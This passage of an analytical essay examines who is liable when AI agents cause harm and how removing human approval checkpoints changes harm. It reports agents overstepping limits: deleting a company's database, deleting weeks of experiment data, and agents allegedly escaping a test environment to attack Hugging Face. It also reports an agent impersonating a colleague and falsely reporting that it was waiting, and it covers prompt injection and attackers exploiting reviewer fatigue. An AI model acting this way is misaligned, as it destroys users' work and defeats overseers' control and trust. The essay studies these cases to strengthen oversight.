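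Responsibility falls next on PocketOS. It should have kept a recent backup elsewhere, which is an ordinary precaution with or without AI, and its customers could not do this for themselves. Its mistake with the token is more forgivable if, as Crane says, Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do.

Cursor's share of the responsibility is harder to judge because it is unclear whether the product asked for approval. If Cursor offered an enforced approval prompt and someone switched it off, the user bears more of the responsibility. If Cursor relied on instructing the model to ask, it let customers depend on a safeguard that it had reason to think could fail. Anthropic shaped the tendency that started the sequence, but it controlled neither the token nor the backups and could not see the company's systems. Its responsibility extends to every product that uses the model but covers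 only a small part of what went wrong in this one.

The agent itself is a poor candidate for blame because it can't compensate anyone, and its own account is weak evidence of why it acted. This leaves a gap in moral accountability, since nobody can reliably explain why the agent deleted a volume instead of reporting a bad credential, even if each company can explain its own decisions.

The car rental businesses needed somebody to answer to them on Saturday morning, long before anyone could apportion blame, and Crane did. On Kiener's view, he owed them that even if he had taken every reasonable precaution.

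Suppose a prompt had appeared showing "volumeDelete" and a string of characters, and a tired developer had pressed "yes". Accounts of the incident would have named her first. But Railway's API would still have left as little room for error, the token would still have had as much power, and the backups would still have been poorly placed. She would have been partly responsible, but that should not have reduced anyone else's responsibility.

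## Whom does the law hold liable for what an agent does?

The car rental businesses that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion could not have sued the agent, because an AI system is not a legal person and owns nothing. They would have needed a person or company to sue, and a rule that made that defendant pay. Four areas of law offer such rules, which courts and legislators developed for people and ordinary goods.

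| Area of law | What a court asks | Why an AI agent is awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | What did the parties promise each other? | The seller usually writes the terms, and the victim may have no contract with it |
| Negligence | Did someone fail to take reasonable care, and should they have foreseen the harm? | Nobody predicted the particular action |
| Agency | Did the agent act within the authority its principal gave it? | Software can't accept duties or pay damages |
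| Product liability | Was the product defective? | One bad action doesn't prove a defect, and some laws cover only physical goods |

When a person has approved an agent's action at a permission prompt, the obvious first question for a negligence court is whether that person was careful. Without a prompt, the court has to look further back, at who chose the settings, who granted the access and who decided that nobody needed to watch.

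### Why an AI agent isn't an agent in law

In law, an agent is someone, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under her control. The principal bears the consequences of what the agent does within its authority, and the agent owes her certain duties in return. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that US courts treat as authoritative, limits agents to people, organisations and other bodies that can hold rights and obligations, so software does not qualify.

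*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) therefore uses agency law's long history with human agents to identify four problems, rather than applying that law directly to AI. The request to clean up old branches raises all four.

- *Information.* The coding agent has seen which branches it checked and which it skipped, and the developer hasn't. A human agent must tell the principal any facts she would want to know. It is hard to hold a model to that duty when researchers can't reliably establish what it "knows" or whether it reports it accurately.
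- *Authority.* Instructions always leave gaps. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying which customers it may target or how. The law expects a human agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants, and sometimes to go back and ask.
- *Loyalty.* A human agent must put the principal's interests first. An AI agent may have no interests of its own, but a company with interests built it, and the agent could use a customer's confidential data for that company's marketing.
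- *Delegation.* A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach her. Coding agents launch other agents routinely.

The usual remedies for these problems work less well on AI agents. Employers motivate people with bonuses and penalties, but an agent doesn't need money and often fails for lack of competence rather than motivation. Supervision is slow and expensive, and Kolt cites three legal scholars who see something circular in having people monitor systems meant to outperform them. As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the information to intervene before it is complete.

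Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, go further and argue that the comparison with human agents fails at every level. Their argument has three parts:

1. An agency relationship needs an identifiable principal and agent. The company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the developer of the product and the user all shape what an AI agent does, and the user can't see or change most of it.
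2. An AI agent can't reliably fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another case, agents handed over 124 emails containing details such as bank accounts after someone who was not their owner called the request urgent.
3. The threat of liability keeps human agents honest because they have money, a reputation and their freedom to lose. An AI agent has none of these.

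The third point is weaker than it seems, because liability can work by deterring the people who can change the software, and the companies that make agents have plenty of money and reputation to lose. Cheong and colleagues answer that the rule making employers liable for their employees doesn't fit AI products, and that it is hard to trace a bad action to one company among many. These objections are about which rule to use and about evidence, and new rules could address both.

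*Agents Aren't Agents* arrives at one such rule using the example of LitAI, a hypothetical literary agency whose software pitches a new author's book to hundreds of publishers. The software can't be the author's legal agent, so the only plausible candidate is LitAI itself, which would have to take full responsibility for everything the software does. This rule works well for a company that sells a service in its own name. It fits a coding agent less naturally, because Cursor supplied a tool that PocketOS put to use, and never undertook to run PocketOS's servers.

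Whoever counts as the agent, the user may not be the only one giving it orders. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they exert persistent and largely hidden influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. Anthropic acted as one in August 2026, when it changed Claude Code's default and thereby altered what the agent did for users whose own instructions stayed the same. Lee argues that agency law cannot deal adequately with such a party, but wants to adapt the law rather than abandon it.

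Applying agency law without adapting it could reward people for supervising AI agents less. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal exercises. A company that switched off every approval prompt might then have a better defence than one that kept them. The Restatement limits this danger, because a principal is also liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. Under a comparable rule for AI, switching off the prompts could itself count as carelessness.

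Kolt proposes allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the PocketOS case, these criteria suggest holding Railway liable, since it could have delayed the deletion for every customer at once, rather than a lone developer who can neither inspect the model nor pay for a lost database.

### The view that existing law is enough

The strongest official support for relying on existing law comes from England. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) sets out how the law treats harm that nobody caused deliberately. It was written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), it concludes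 that contract, negligence and product liability already provide the necessary tools, and that England needs no special liability regime for AI. The statement does not bind any court, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

Like the critics, the taskforce starts from the fact that AI is not a legal person, but it draws the opposite conclusion. Since nobody can be vicariously liable for software, courts must look at what people did. According to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully, as for any other wrongful act at work. A hospital trust that owes a duty directly to its patients can't escape that duty by blaming the company that supplied a faulty AI tool. Whittaker sat on the expert group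 behind the statement, so he knows it well but isn't neutral about it.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce thinks it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much will depend on how autonomous the system was and how much supervision it had or should have had.

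The words "of the kind" resolve much of what troubled Matthias, because negligence law has never required a defendant to predict the particular act. Replit's agent had done something very similar nine months before Cursor's agent deleted the PocketOS database in April 2026, so a court could easily find that this kind of accident was foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted which volume would be deleted or when.

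If this test counts supervision that someone "should have exercised", a company can't improve its position by giving up control, as Oliver worries it could. Pinsent Masons reads the statement as making developers more exposed to liability the more their systems can do without human input.

The reasoning has limits, and several of them matter for agents.

**General-purpose models.** The taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow application is likely to be liable if it is careless, but the developer of a general-purpose model is mostly unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. On that view, Cursor would be at greater risk than Anthropic in the PocketOS case. Anthropic's position would be weaker in a case involving Claude Code, since it makes both the model and the product. Kolt warns that a similar rule, under which specialised agents must meet a higher standard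 of care, might lead rich companies to avoid building such agents and leave them to smaller firms that make less reliable ones.

**Attackers.** Developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses their AI, unless the system was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The legal result of the same deletion could therefore depend on its cause. If an agent deletes a branch because it is overeager, the general rule on autonomous acts applies. If it does so because of a prompt injection, the developer can at least blame an attacker, although prompt injection is now so well known that failing to guard against it may also be careless.

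A court can reduce a claimant's damages if the claimant was partly to blame, for instance by ignoring a product's warnings or failing to step in when errors first appeared. If PocketOS sued Cursor, Cursor could point to the badly stored token and the missing backups. That argument would be much weaker against the rental businesses, which knew nothing about either.

**Financial loss.** English negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards them. When an agent deletes a database, most of the loss is lost business and days of extra work. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* highlights a possible way round this limit. The taskforce suggests that an application developer might take on a duty of care by issuing software updates. Coding agents receive updates constantly, so the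 suggestion could matter a great deal if courts accept it.

The taskforce also says that professionals can be negligent for failing to use AI when competent colleagues would have used it. The same reasoning could eventually count against human approval of an agent's actions. If reviewer models outperformed people in ordinary work as clearly as Anthropic's did in its experiment, a company that relied on tired employees clicking "yes" might struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. Relying on the reviewer alone would also be hard to defend, because Anthropic advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves.

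Very few cases about AI harm have reached English courts, so the taskforce's confidence rests on analogy. The taskforce concedes that highly autonomous systems and opaque decisions raise the hardest questions. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final version kept the draft's position but added to the analysis, including on causation. A court might hold a company liable if it materially contributed to the damage, even if the damage might have happened anyway. This could decide a case about an accident like the one at PocketOS, which had five contributors.

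### No defence that the AI did it

California has written part of this view into law. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not raise the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law doesn't make anyone liable for everything an agent does, and the claimant still has to prove a case. The defendant keeps its other defences and may present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and who else was at fault. If PocketOS's customers sued Cursor in California, Cursor could not avoid liability merely by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It could argue that nobody would have expected the agent to find a powerful token in an unrelated file, and the court would have to decide whether that was true.

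The word "used" in AB 316 puts users in the same position as developers. A business that lets an agent run overnight can't blame the agent for damaging somebody else's system. AB 316 rules out that defense but doesn't say how to divide the loss among the people and companies that may be liable.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest test so far concerns the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that governments have used against polluters and makers of lead paint. Bonta wants the court to impose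 penalties on OpenAI, make it give up profits from the conduct and order it to change its practices. He is not asking for compensation for Hugging Face.

Bonta rejects the idea that the agents went "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He supports this with a chain of allegations:

- OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
- It knew that its models could find new security holes and sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task.
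- It left out or removed the safeguards of its public products while experimenting with new models.
- The testing environment had flaws that the agents could exploit, and OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had escaped from it.
- It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.

On this theory, running dangerous models in a weak enclosure without proper oversight is enough to make OpenAI liable, even if nobody there foresaw an attack on Hugging Face in particular. No one could have approved each step taken by hundreds of agents, so the alleged failure lies in the containment and monitoring that should have made approval unnecessary, not in the lack of a permission prompt.

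Bonta's use of OpenAI's own warnings is the most questionable part of his argument. The warnings show that the company knew of the danger, but if a court gave them much weight, other companies would learn to say less about risk. The alleged missed signs are better evidence because they concern this testing environment and came early enough for someone to act. Even if the attack was foreseeable, Bonta still has to show that OpenAI broke the law by misleading people or creating a nuisance, and OpenAI can argue that it took precautions, even though they failed.

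OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. The suit is at an early stage, and its claims are still allegations. Pennsylvania's attorney general also joined a coalition of 15 that demanded information from OpenAI about the breach, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

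Congress may settle part of the question. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Hugging Face is clearly a third party. PocketOS might not count as one because it chose to use the agent that harmed it, although its customers would have a better claim. The draft has only one Republican backer.

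### When the law requires a person

Liability rules give companies a reason to keep a person involved, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess credit or decide on public benefits. An agent that sorts job applications and rejects some of them would probably qualify as high-risk, though one that tidies a code repository normally would not.

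Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

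None of this generally requires a person to approve each action. The Act comes close only for remote identification of people by their faces or other physical traits, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a person on the loop with enough information and a working stop button may be sufficient.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the listed high-risk areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law. No court has therefore had to decide whether approving something without reading it would count as oversight.

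It probably would not, but different parties could be at fault. Suppose an agent shows a recruiter each rejection with the candidate's record and the reasons, and she clicks "approve" forty times without looking. The provider may have met its duty, since it designed a system that a person could oversee. Her employer would have more trouble if it gave her four hundred cases a day, because a reviewer with no time to read the cases has no real authority to refuse. If the agent instead shows only a candidate number and a button, the provider's design prevents effective oversight, however conscientious the recruiter is.

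Article 14's mention of automation bias strengthens this reading, because it shows that legislators expected people to defer to machines and wanted providers to plan for it. The evidence about approval fatigue also makes it harder for a company to claim later that it never expected users to stop reading approval requests.

### What counts as a defective agent?

Under product liability, the injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless or should have foreseen it. This could suit agents well, because the injured person doesn't have to find the employee who made a mistake. Whether product liability applies depends on whether software is a product.

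In England, product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI inside a physical object such as a robot, but Whittaker explains that it is unlikely to cover pure software. The Law Commission plans to review this. In the United States, state officials are testing in court whether AI software counts as a product. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes a suit that treats ChatGPT as a defective product, though the suit concerns harm from a chatbot's conversations, not an agent's actions.

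The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software and AI as products, whether they are downloaded or used online. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its foreseeable use and whether it can keep learning after it is sold.

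The directive also helps claimants who have little evidence, such as someone who has only a deleted folder and an agent's unreliable account of why it deleted it. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

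But the directive protects only individuals, and only against death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. A family whose agent erased its photographs could claim compensation, but PocketOS and its customers could not, because they are businesses and the database was a professional one. The man whose agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos could not claim either, because he stood to lose only money. Much of the harm that coding and computer-use agents have caused so far therefore falls outside the directive.

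In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over somebody's fault. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses such as PocketOS must rely on contracts and on each country's own fault rules, and usually have to prove that causal link themselves.

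It is also unclear what safety people are entitled to expect from an agent. One wrong deletion doesn't show a defect, just as one crash doesn't show that a car is badly made. A claimant would have a stronger case against a design choice, such as relying on an instruction to the model when the product could have blocked the command until a person responded. Users who had seen the agent ask before every earlier deletion would have good reason to expect it to ask before the next one.

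### Records, contracts and chains of agents

All of these rules can be applied only if someone can establish what happened. For example, if Cursor showed a permission prompt at PocketOS, much of the liability could shift from the tool maker to the user, but nobody has publicly established whether it did. A&O Shearman expects evidence and causation to be central to AI disputes, and lists record-keeping and human oversight among the practical safeguards. Yet Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that most of the developers they surveyed neither kept nor audited a log.

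An ordinary log may not give a court enough evidence. It can record that a command ran at 2.14 a.m. and that a reviewer model allowed it, but a court would also want to know which instruction the reviewer treated as consent, who set the permission rules, and whether the user or a default turned on automatic review. Kolt discusses a proposal that combines logging with continuous monitoring and identifiers that mark an action as an agent's work. The company that runs the agent would hold most of these records, and it may be the defendant. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted documents, and a private claimant has far less power than he does to obtain records.

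Contracts can shift the loss before any court sees the evidence. The taskforce expects contract to be the main way of dividing liability among the companies that build and supply AI, and the parties are largely free to choose how to divide it. That is reasonable for two large companies with lawyers. But an ordinary user accepts standard terms, and *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that these often require arbitration, rule out class actions and cap what the provider will pay. Google's terms, for example, hold the user responsible for what Gemini does in Chrome. By Kolt's test, such terms are close to the reverse of a sensible allocation, because the user is least able to prevent the mistake and has the least money to repair it.

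Such terms have limits. A contract between PocketOS and Cursor doesn't take away the rights of a rental business that never signed it. Under the revised EU directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured consumer. But the directive doesn't protect business users in this way, and they are the ones who give agents access to live databases.

Responsibility is hardest to trace when agents work for other agents. Suppose a developer asks one agent to tidy a project, that agent delegates some of the work to a second agent from another company, and the second agent deletes a branch. The developer didn't choose the second agent and may not know it exists. She has no contract with its maker, and its only instructions came from the first agent. Under the Restatement, a human agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, but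 an AI agent can't bear that responsibility. Kolt asks whether the second agent should report only to the first agent or also to the person at the start of the chain. This question is legally unsettled. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whom Kolt quotes, compares abandoned agents to space junk, because there may be no way to tell who launched them or who has the authority to turn them off.

People outside the chain may also object to the agent being there at all. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. In March 2026, a federal judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed, because Comet had permission to enter the accounts from customers but not from Amazon, and ordered Perplexity to stop. An appeals court then put the order on hold. An approval prompt can't resolve this kind of dispute, because even a customer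 who reads and approves every step can consent only for herself.

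## How does the amount and mix of harm change when the checkpoint is removed?

One way to estimate the effect of removing a checkpoint is to treat it as a filter. An agent attempts some number of actions (N), a share of them would do harm (h), and a reviewer stops a share of the harmful ones, which is the catch rate (c). The expected number of harms is:

N × h × (1 − c)

With no reviewer, c is zero and the expected number of harms is N × h. Removing the checkpoint therefore multiplies the expected number of harms by 1/(1 − c), where c is its value with the reviewer in place.

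Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions and 0.1% of them, or ten, are harmful. That rate is realistic for some agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs on software, computer-use and science tasks and found 65 unsafe actions. At the average run lengths reported in the paper, that is about one in 1,200 steps.

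Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, 8.6 of the ten harms get through on average, so removing the reviewer multiplies the number of harms by about 1.16. If we assume a careful reviewer catches 90%, one gets through, so removing her multiplies the number by ten. The multiplier depends only on the catch rate, but whether the increase is tolerable also depends on N and h, because ten times a very small number of harms may still be small.

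If a reviewer model replaces the person, the number of harms is multiplied by the model's miss rate divided by the person's. In Anthropic's experiment, the model missed 116 of the 1,053 commands and the testers missed 910, so the replacement cuts harms by about 87%. Replacing a careful reviewer who catches 90% raises harms by about 10%. The increase is 70% if the harms resemble the overeager actions that Anthropic collected from real sessions, because the model missed 17% of those.

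The catch rate has to be measured against all harmful actions, including those that never reach the reviewer. For the test by Ji and colleagues, the formula should therefore use 19%, even though auto mode's reviewer stopped about 30% of the unauthorised actions it examined.

### Catch rates that differ by type of harm

A single catch rate doesn't show how the mix of harm changes when the checkpoint is removed. Suppose people catch 10% of subtle harms and 99% of glaring ones, and an agent attempts 1,000 subtle harms and 100 glaring ones. With the checkpoint, 900 subtle harms and 1 glaring one get through. Without it, all 1,100 do, so the total rises by about 22% while the number of glaring harms rises from 1 to 100.

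| Type of harm | Attempted | Get through with the checkpoint | Get through without it | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Glaring | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,100 | 901 | 1,100 | 1.2 |

The number of harms rises by only 22%, but the share that are glaring rises from one in 901 to one in 11. If we also assume that a glaring harm does 50 times as much damage as a subtle one, total damage rises more than sixfold. A company that counted only incidents would miss most of the increase in damage.

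Measured catch rates do vary by type, though few are as far apart as in the example.

| Reviewer | Type of harm | Catch rate | Removal multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defect in the hardest coding task | 8% | 1.1 |
| The same people | Silent defect in the easiest coding task | 75% | 4 |
| Players of scalex.dev's game | Project scripts with ordinary names | 47.5% | 1.9 |
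| The same players | Obviously destructive commands | 88.3% | 8.5 |
| Anthropic's reviewer model | Overeager actions | 83% | 5.9 |
| The same model | Artificial attempts to send data outside | 94.3% | 18 |
| OpenAI's reviewer model, tested by Trębacz and colleagues | Artificial overeager actions | 90.3% | 10 |
| The same model | Artificial prompt injections | 99.3% | 143 |

The game comes closest to the assumed example. Its players caught more of the conspicuous commands, but they had been warned to expect threats. Anthropic's testers missed most of the plainly dangerous commands they saw. Removing reviewers like them would hardly change the mix of harm, because they already let nearly everything through.

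Replacing a person with a reviewer model also changes the mix of harms. If an agent attempted equal numbers of overeager actions and data leaks, overeager actions would make up three quarters of the remaining harm, based on Anthropic's figures. A larger share of the harms that get past the model would therefore be ones where the danger was clear but it was unclear whether the user had consented.

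The largest multipliers in the table are the least certain, because when a reviewer misses very little, a small change in the miss rate changes the multiplier a lot. OpenAI's 99.3% catch rate covers attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, the catch rate fell to 90.2% and the multiplier from 143 to about 10. They say the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because they weren't serious enough. That may be right, but then the multiplier depends on how serious a case must be to count.

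A company could estimate its own reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, but it would need to plant many. A reviewer who misses one planted error in 100 seems to catch 99%, but the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. In that case, removing the reviewer would multiply the errors that get through by 20 instead of 100.

### Unattended agents do more

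The formula assumes that the agent attempts the same number of actions with or without a checkpoint, but people remove checkpoints so that agents can do more. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If harmful attempts rose in proportion, removing a reviewer who catches 13.6% of them would produce 1.45 times as many harms, compared with 1.16 times if the number of actions stayed the same.

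That proportion is a guess, because pull requests are not the same as actions, and people who adopt auto mode may already have been busier. The harmful share could also change, for example if users gave unattended agents harder jobs or wider access.

Still, the agent would have to attempt far more actions to cancel the benefit of a much better reviewer. With 25% more actions, replacing Anthropic's testers with its model still cuts harms by 84%. Harms would return to their old level only if the agent attempted almost eight times as many actions. Replacing the careful reviewer with a 90% catch rate slightly increases harms even without extra actions, and every extra action adds to the increase.

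### Errors that build up over a long task

The filter formula also treats each action separately, but an agent builds on its earlier steps. The usual starting point is to assume that each of a task's n steps is correct with probability p, regardless of earlier steps, so the chance that every step is correct is pⁿ. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent that gets 99% of steps right has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

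They call this only a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and because one error makes another more likely. Rahman and colleagues found that in software tasks, agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Those jumps are large, but they have a smaller effect on the total number of errors. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, the software figures imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run, compared with 3.0% if errors never carried over. For computer use, the share roughly doubles, from 5.3% to about 11%. The distribution of errors across runs changes more than the total. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, concludes that outcomes tend to split between runs that go fine and runs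 that go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

A person in the loop can help by noticing that a run has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs are never repaired, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about six in ten survive. The probabilities are invented, but the model shows why a reviewer who catches an error early can prevent more than one harm.

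One of the runs they describe shows what such a reviewer would look for. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A permission prompt might have stopped the renaming. After that, no single step was dangerous enough to trigger a prompt, but anyone who glanced at the screen would have seen that the agent was stuck.

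Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs, and in 72% of them, evidence contradicting the agent's mistake appeared before the run failed. In most of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. A developer who approves each command has many chances to notice such evidence, provided she reads more than the command itself. A developer who leaves the agent running overnight sees mainly the end of the run, and Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct.

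Long runs can also lead agents to take destructive actions. Many of the 65 unsafe actions came late, when the agent cleared files or freed resources to keep going. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. The benchmark still scored the task as solved. Three quarters of the unsafe actions were irreversible, so someone who found them the next day could not have undone them.

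### One reviewer for everyone

Replacing many separate reviewers with one shared model can make the worst days much worse, even if the average catch rate stays the same. Suppose 1,000 companies each face the same harmful command once a day, and each has its own reviewer who misses 10% of such commands. If the reviewers fail independently, about 100 companies suffer harm each day, and the number is rarely below 70 or above 130. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use one reviewer model that gives them all the same answer and also misses 10% of such commands. All 1,000 companies then suffer harm on one day in ten, and none do on the other nine. The average is 100 a day in both cases.

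Harms that hit everyone on the same day can do more damage than the same harms spread over ten days, because recovery depends on people and systems with limited capacity. Railway could give one customer's lost database its full attention, but it would have struggled with 1,000 at once. Attackers add to the danger, because someone who discovers the command that the shared model misses can use it on every company at once, without waiting for the failure to happen by chance.

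The general argument is older than AI agents. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces it to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate, independent evaluators would.

Real AI reviewers are less uniform than those in the example. Anthropic gives every user's reviewer the same core instructions, but users can add their own rules, and the model judges each command in the context of its own conversation. People are also less independent than the example assumes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program without communicating, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

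Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, running 48 programs written by coding agents on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so a second opinion helps even when the errors overlap.

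Asking the same model again helps much less than getting an independent check. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Claude Code uses Claude models for both the agent and its reviewer, so the two may share blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself.

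Anthropic's experiment gives a rough check on whether a person is a good backup for a reviewer model. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were less useful where the model failed. The missed commands may simply have been hard to judge. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any two reviewers tend to fail together on hard cases, even if they don't think alike. If so, more information about the command would help more than a different reviewer.

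One clear advantage of a shared reviewer is that its maker can fix it for everyone at once, which nobody can do for large numbers of tired developers. When Apollo Research found attacks that auto mode missed, Anthropic revised the model.

### When asking more often makes review worse

A person's catch rate also depends on how much she has to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem as oversight saturation, in which agents act faster than people can check them and scrutiny can weaken long before anything visibly fails. Past some point, sending more of a risky agent's actions to a person could therefore make the system less safe.

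*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) models this with 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. An AI model scores the risk of each action from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer who tires. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

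When a scoring model decides which of an AI agent's actions go to a human reviewer, the safest threshold is an intermediate one. With a low threshold, the reviewer sees nearly every action and is exhausted when many of the dangerous ones arrive. Raising the threshold keeps her fresh but lets more dangerous actions run without her review.

| Reviews before she starts to tire | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
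|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a model run on scored actions, not a study of people. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to human reviewers, and says the result follows directly from that choice, so we can learn little about real developers from the size of the effect. The harmful share in the filter formula also depends on who judges the actions. Three AI personas standing in for human reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, with one calling 87 of the 125 safe and another only 45.

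Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late. That 12-point drop raises the number of harms by about 14%. The same drop from an assumed catch rate of 90% to 78% would more than double the number of harms, so fatigue increases harm by a larger percentage when reviewers start out catching more.

An attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, again with a capacity of 25, a system that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer lets the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A system that sends only 26% blocks it until there are about 100 routine actions. Removing some prompts can reduce harm if most of those removed are for routine actions.

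### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts harmful actions that get past the checkpoint, so it gives the same result for a person and a model with the same catch rate, even though they differ in the checkpoint's other three jobs.

The amount of harm can depend on whether acting without consent counts as a harm in itself. Suppose an agent proposes to delete 100 branches on a shared server, and their owner would agree to lose 95 of them. If she reads the list, she approves 95 deletions and refuses five. If the agent deletes all 100 without asking, the formula gives five harms, because she would have agreed to the rest. Someone who thinks that acting on another person's property without permission is wrong in itself would count 100, because she didn't actually agree to any of them.

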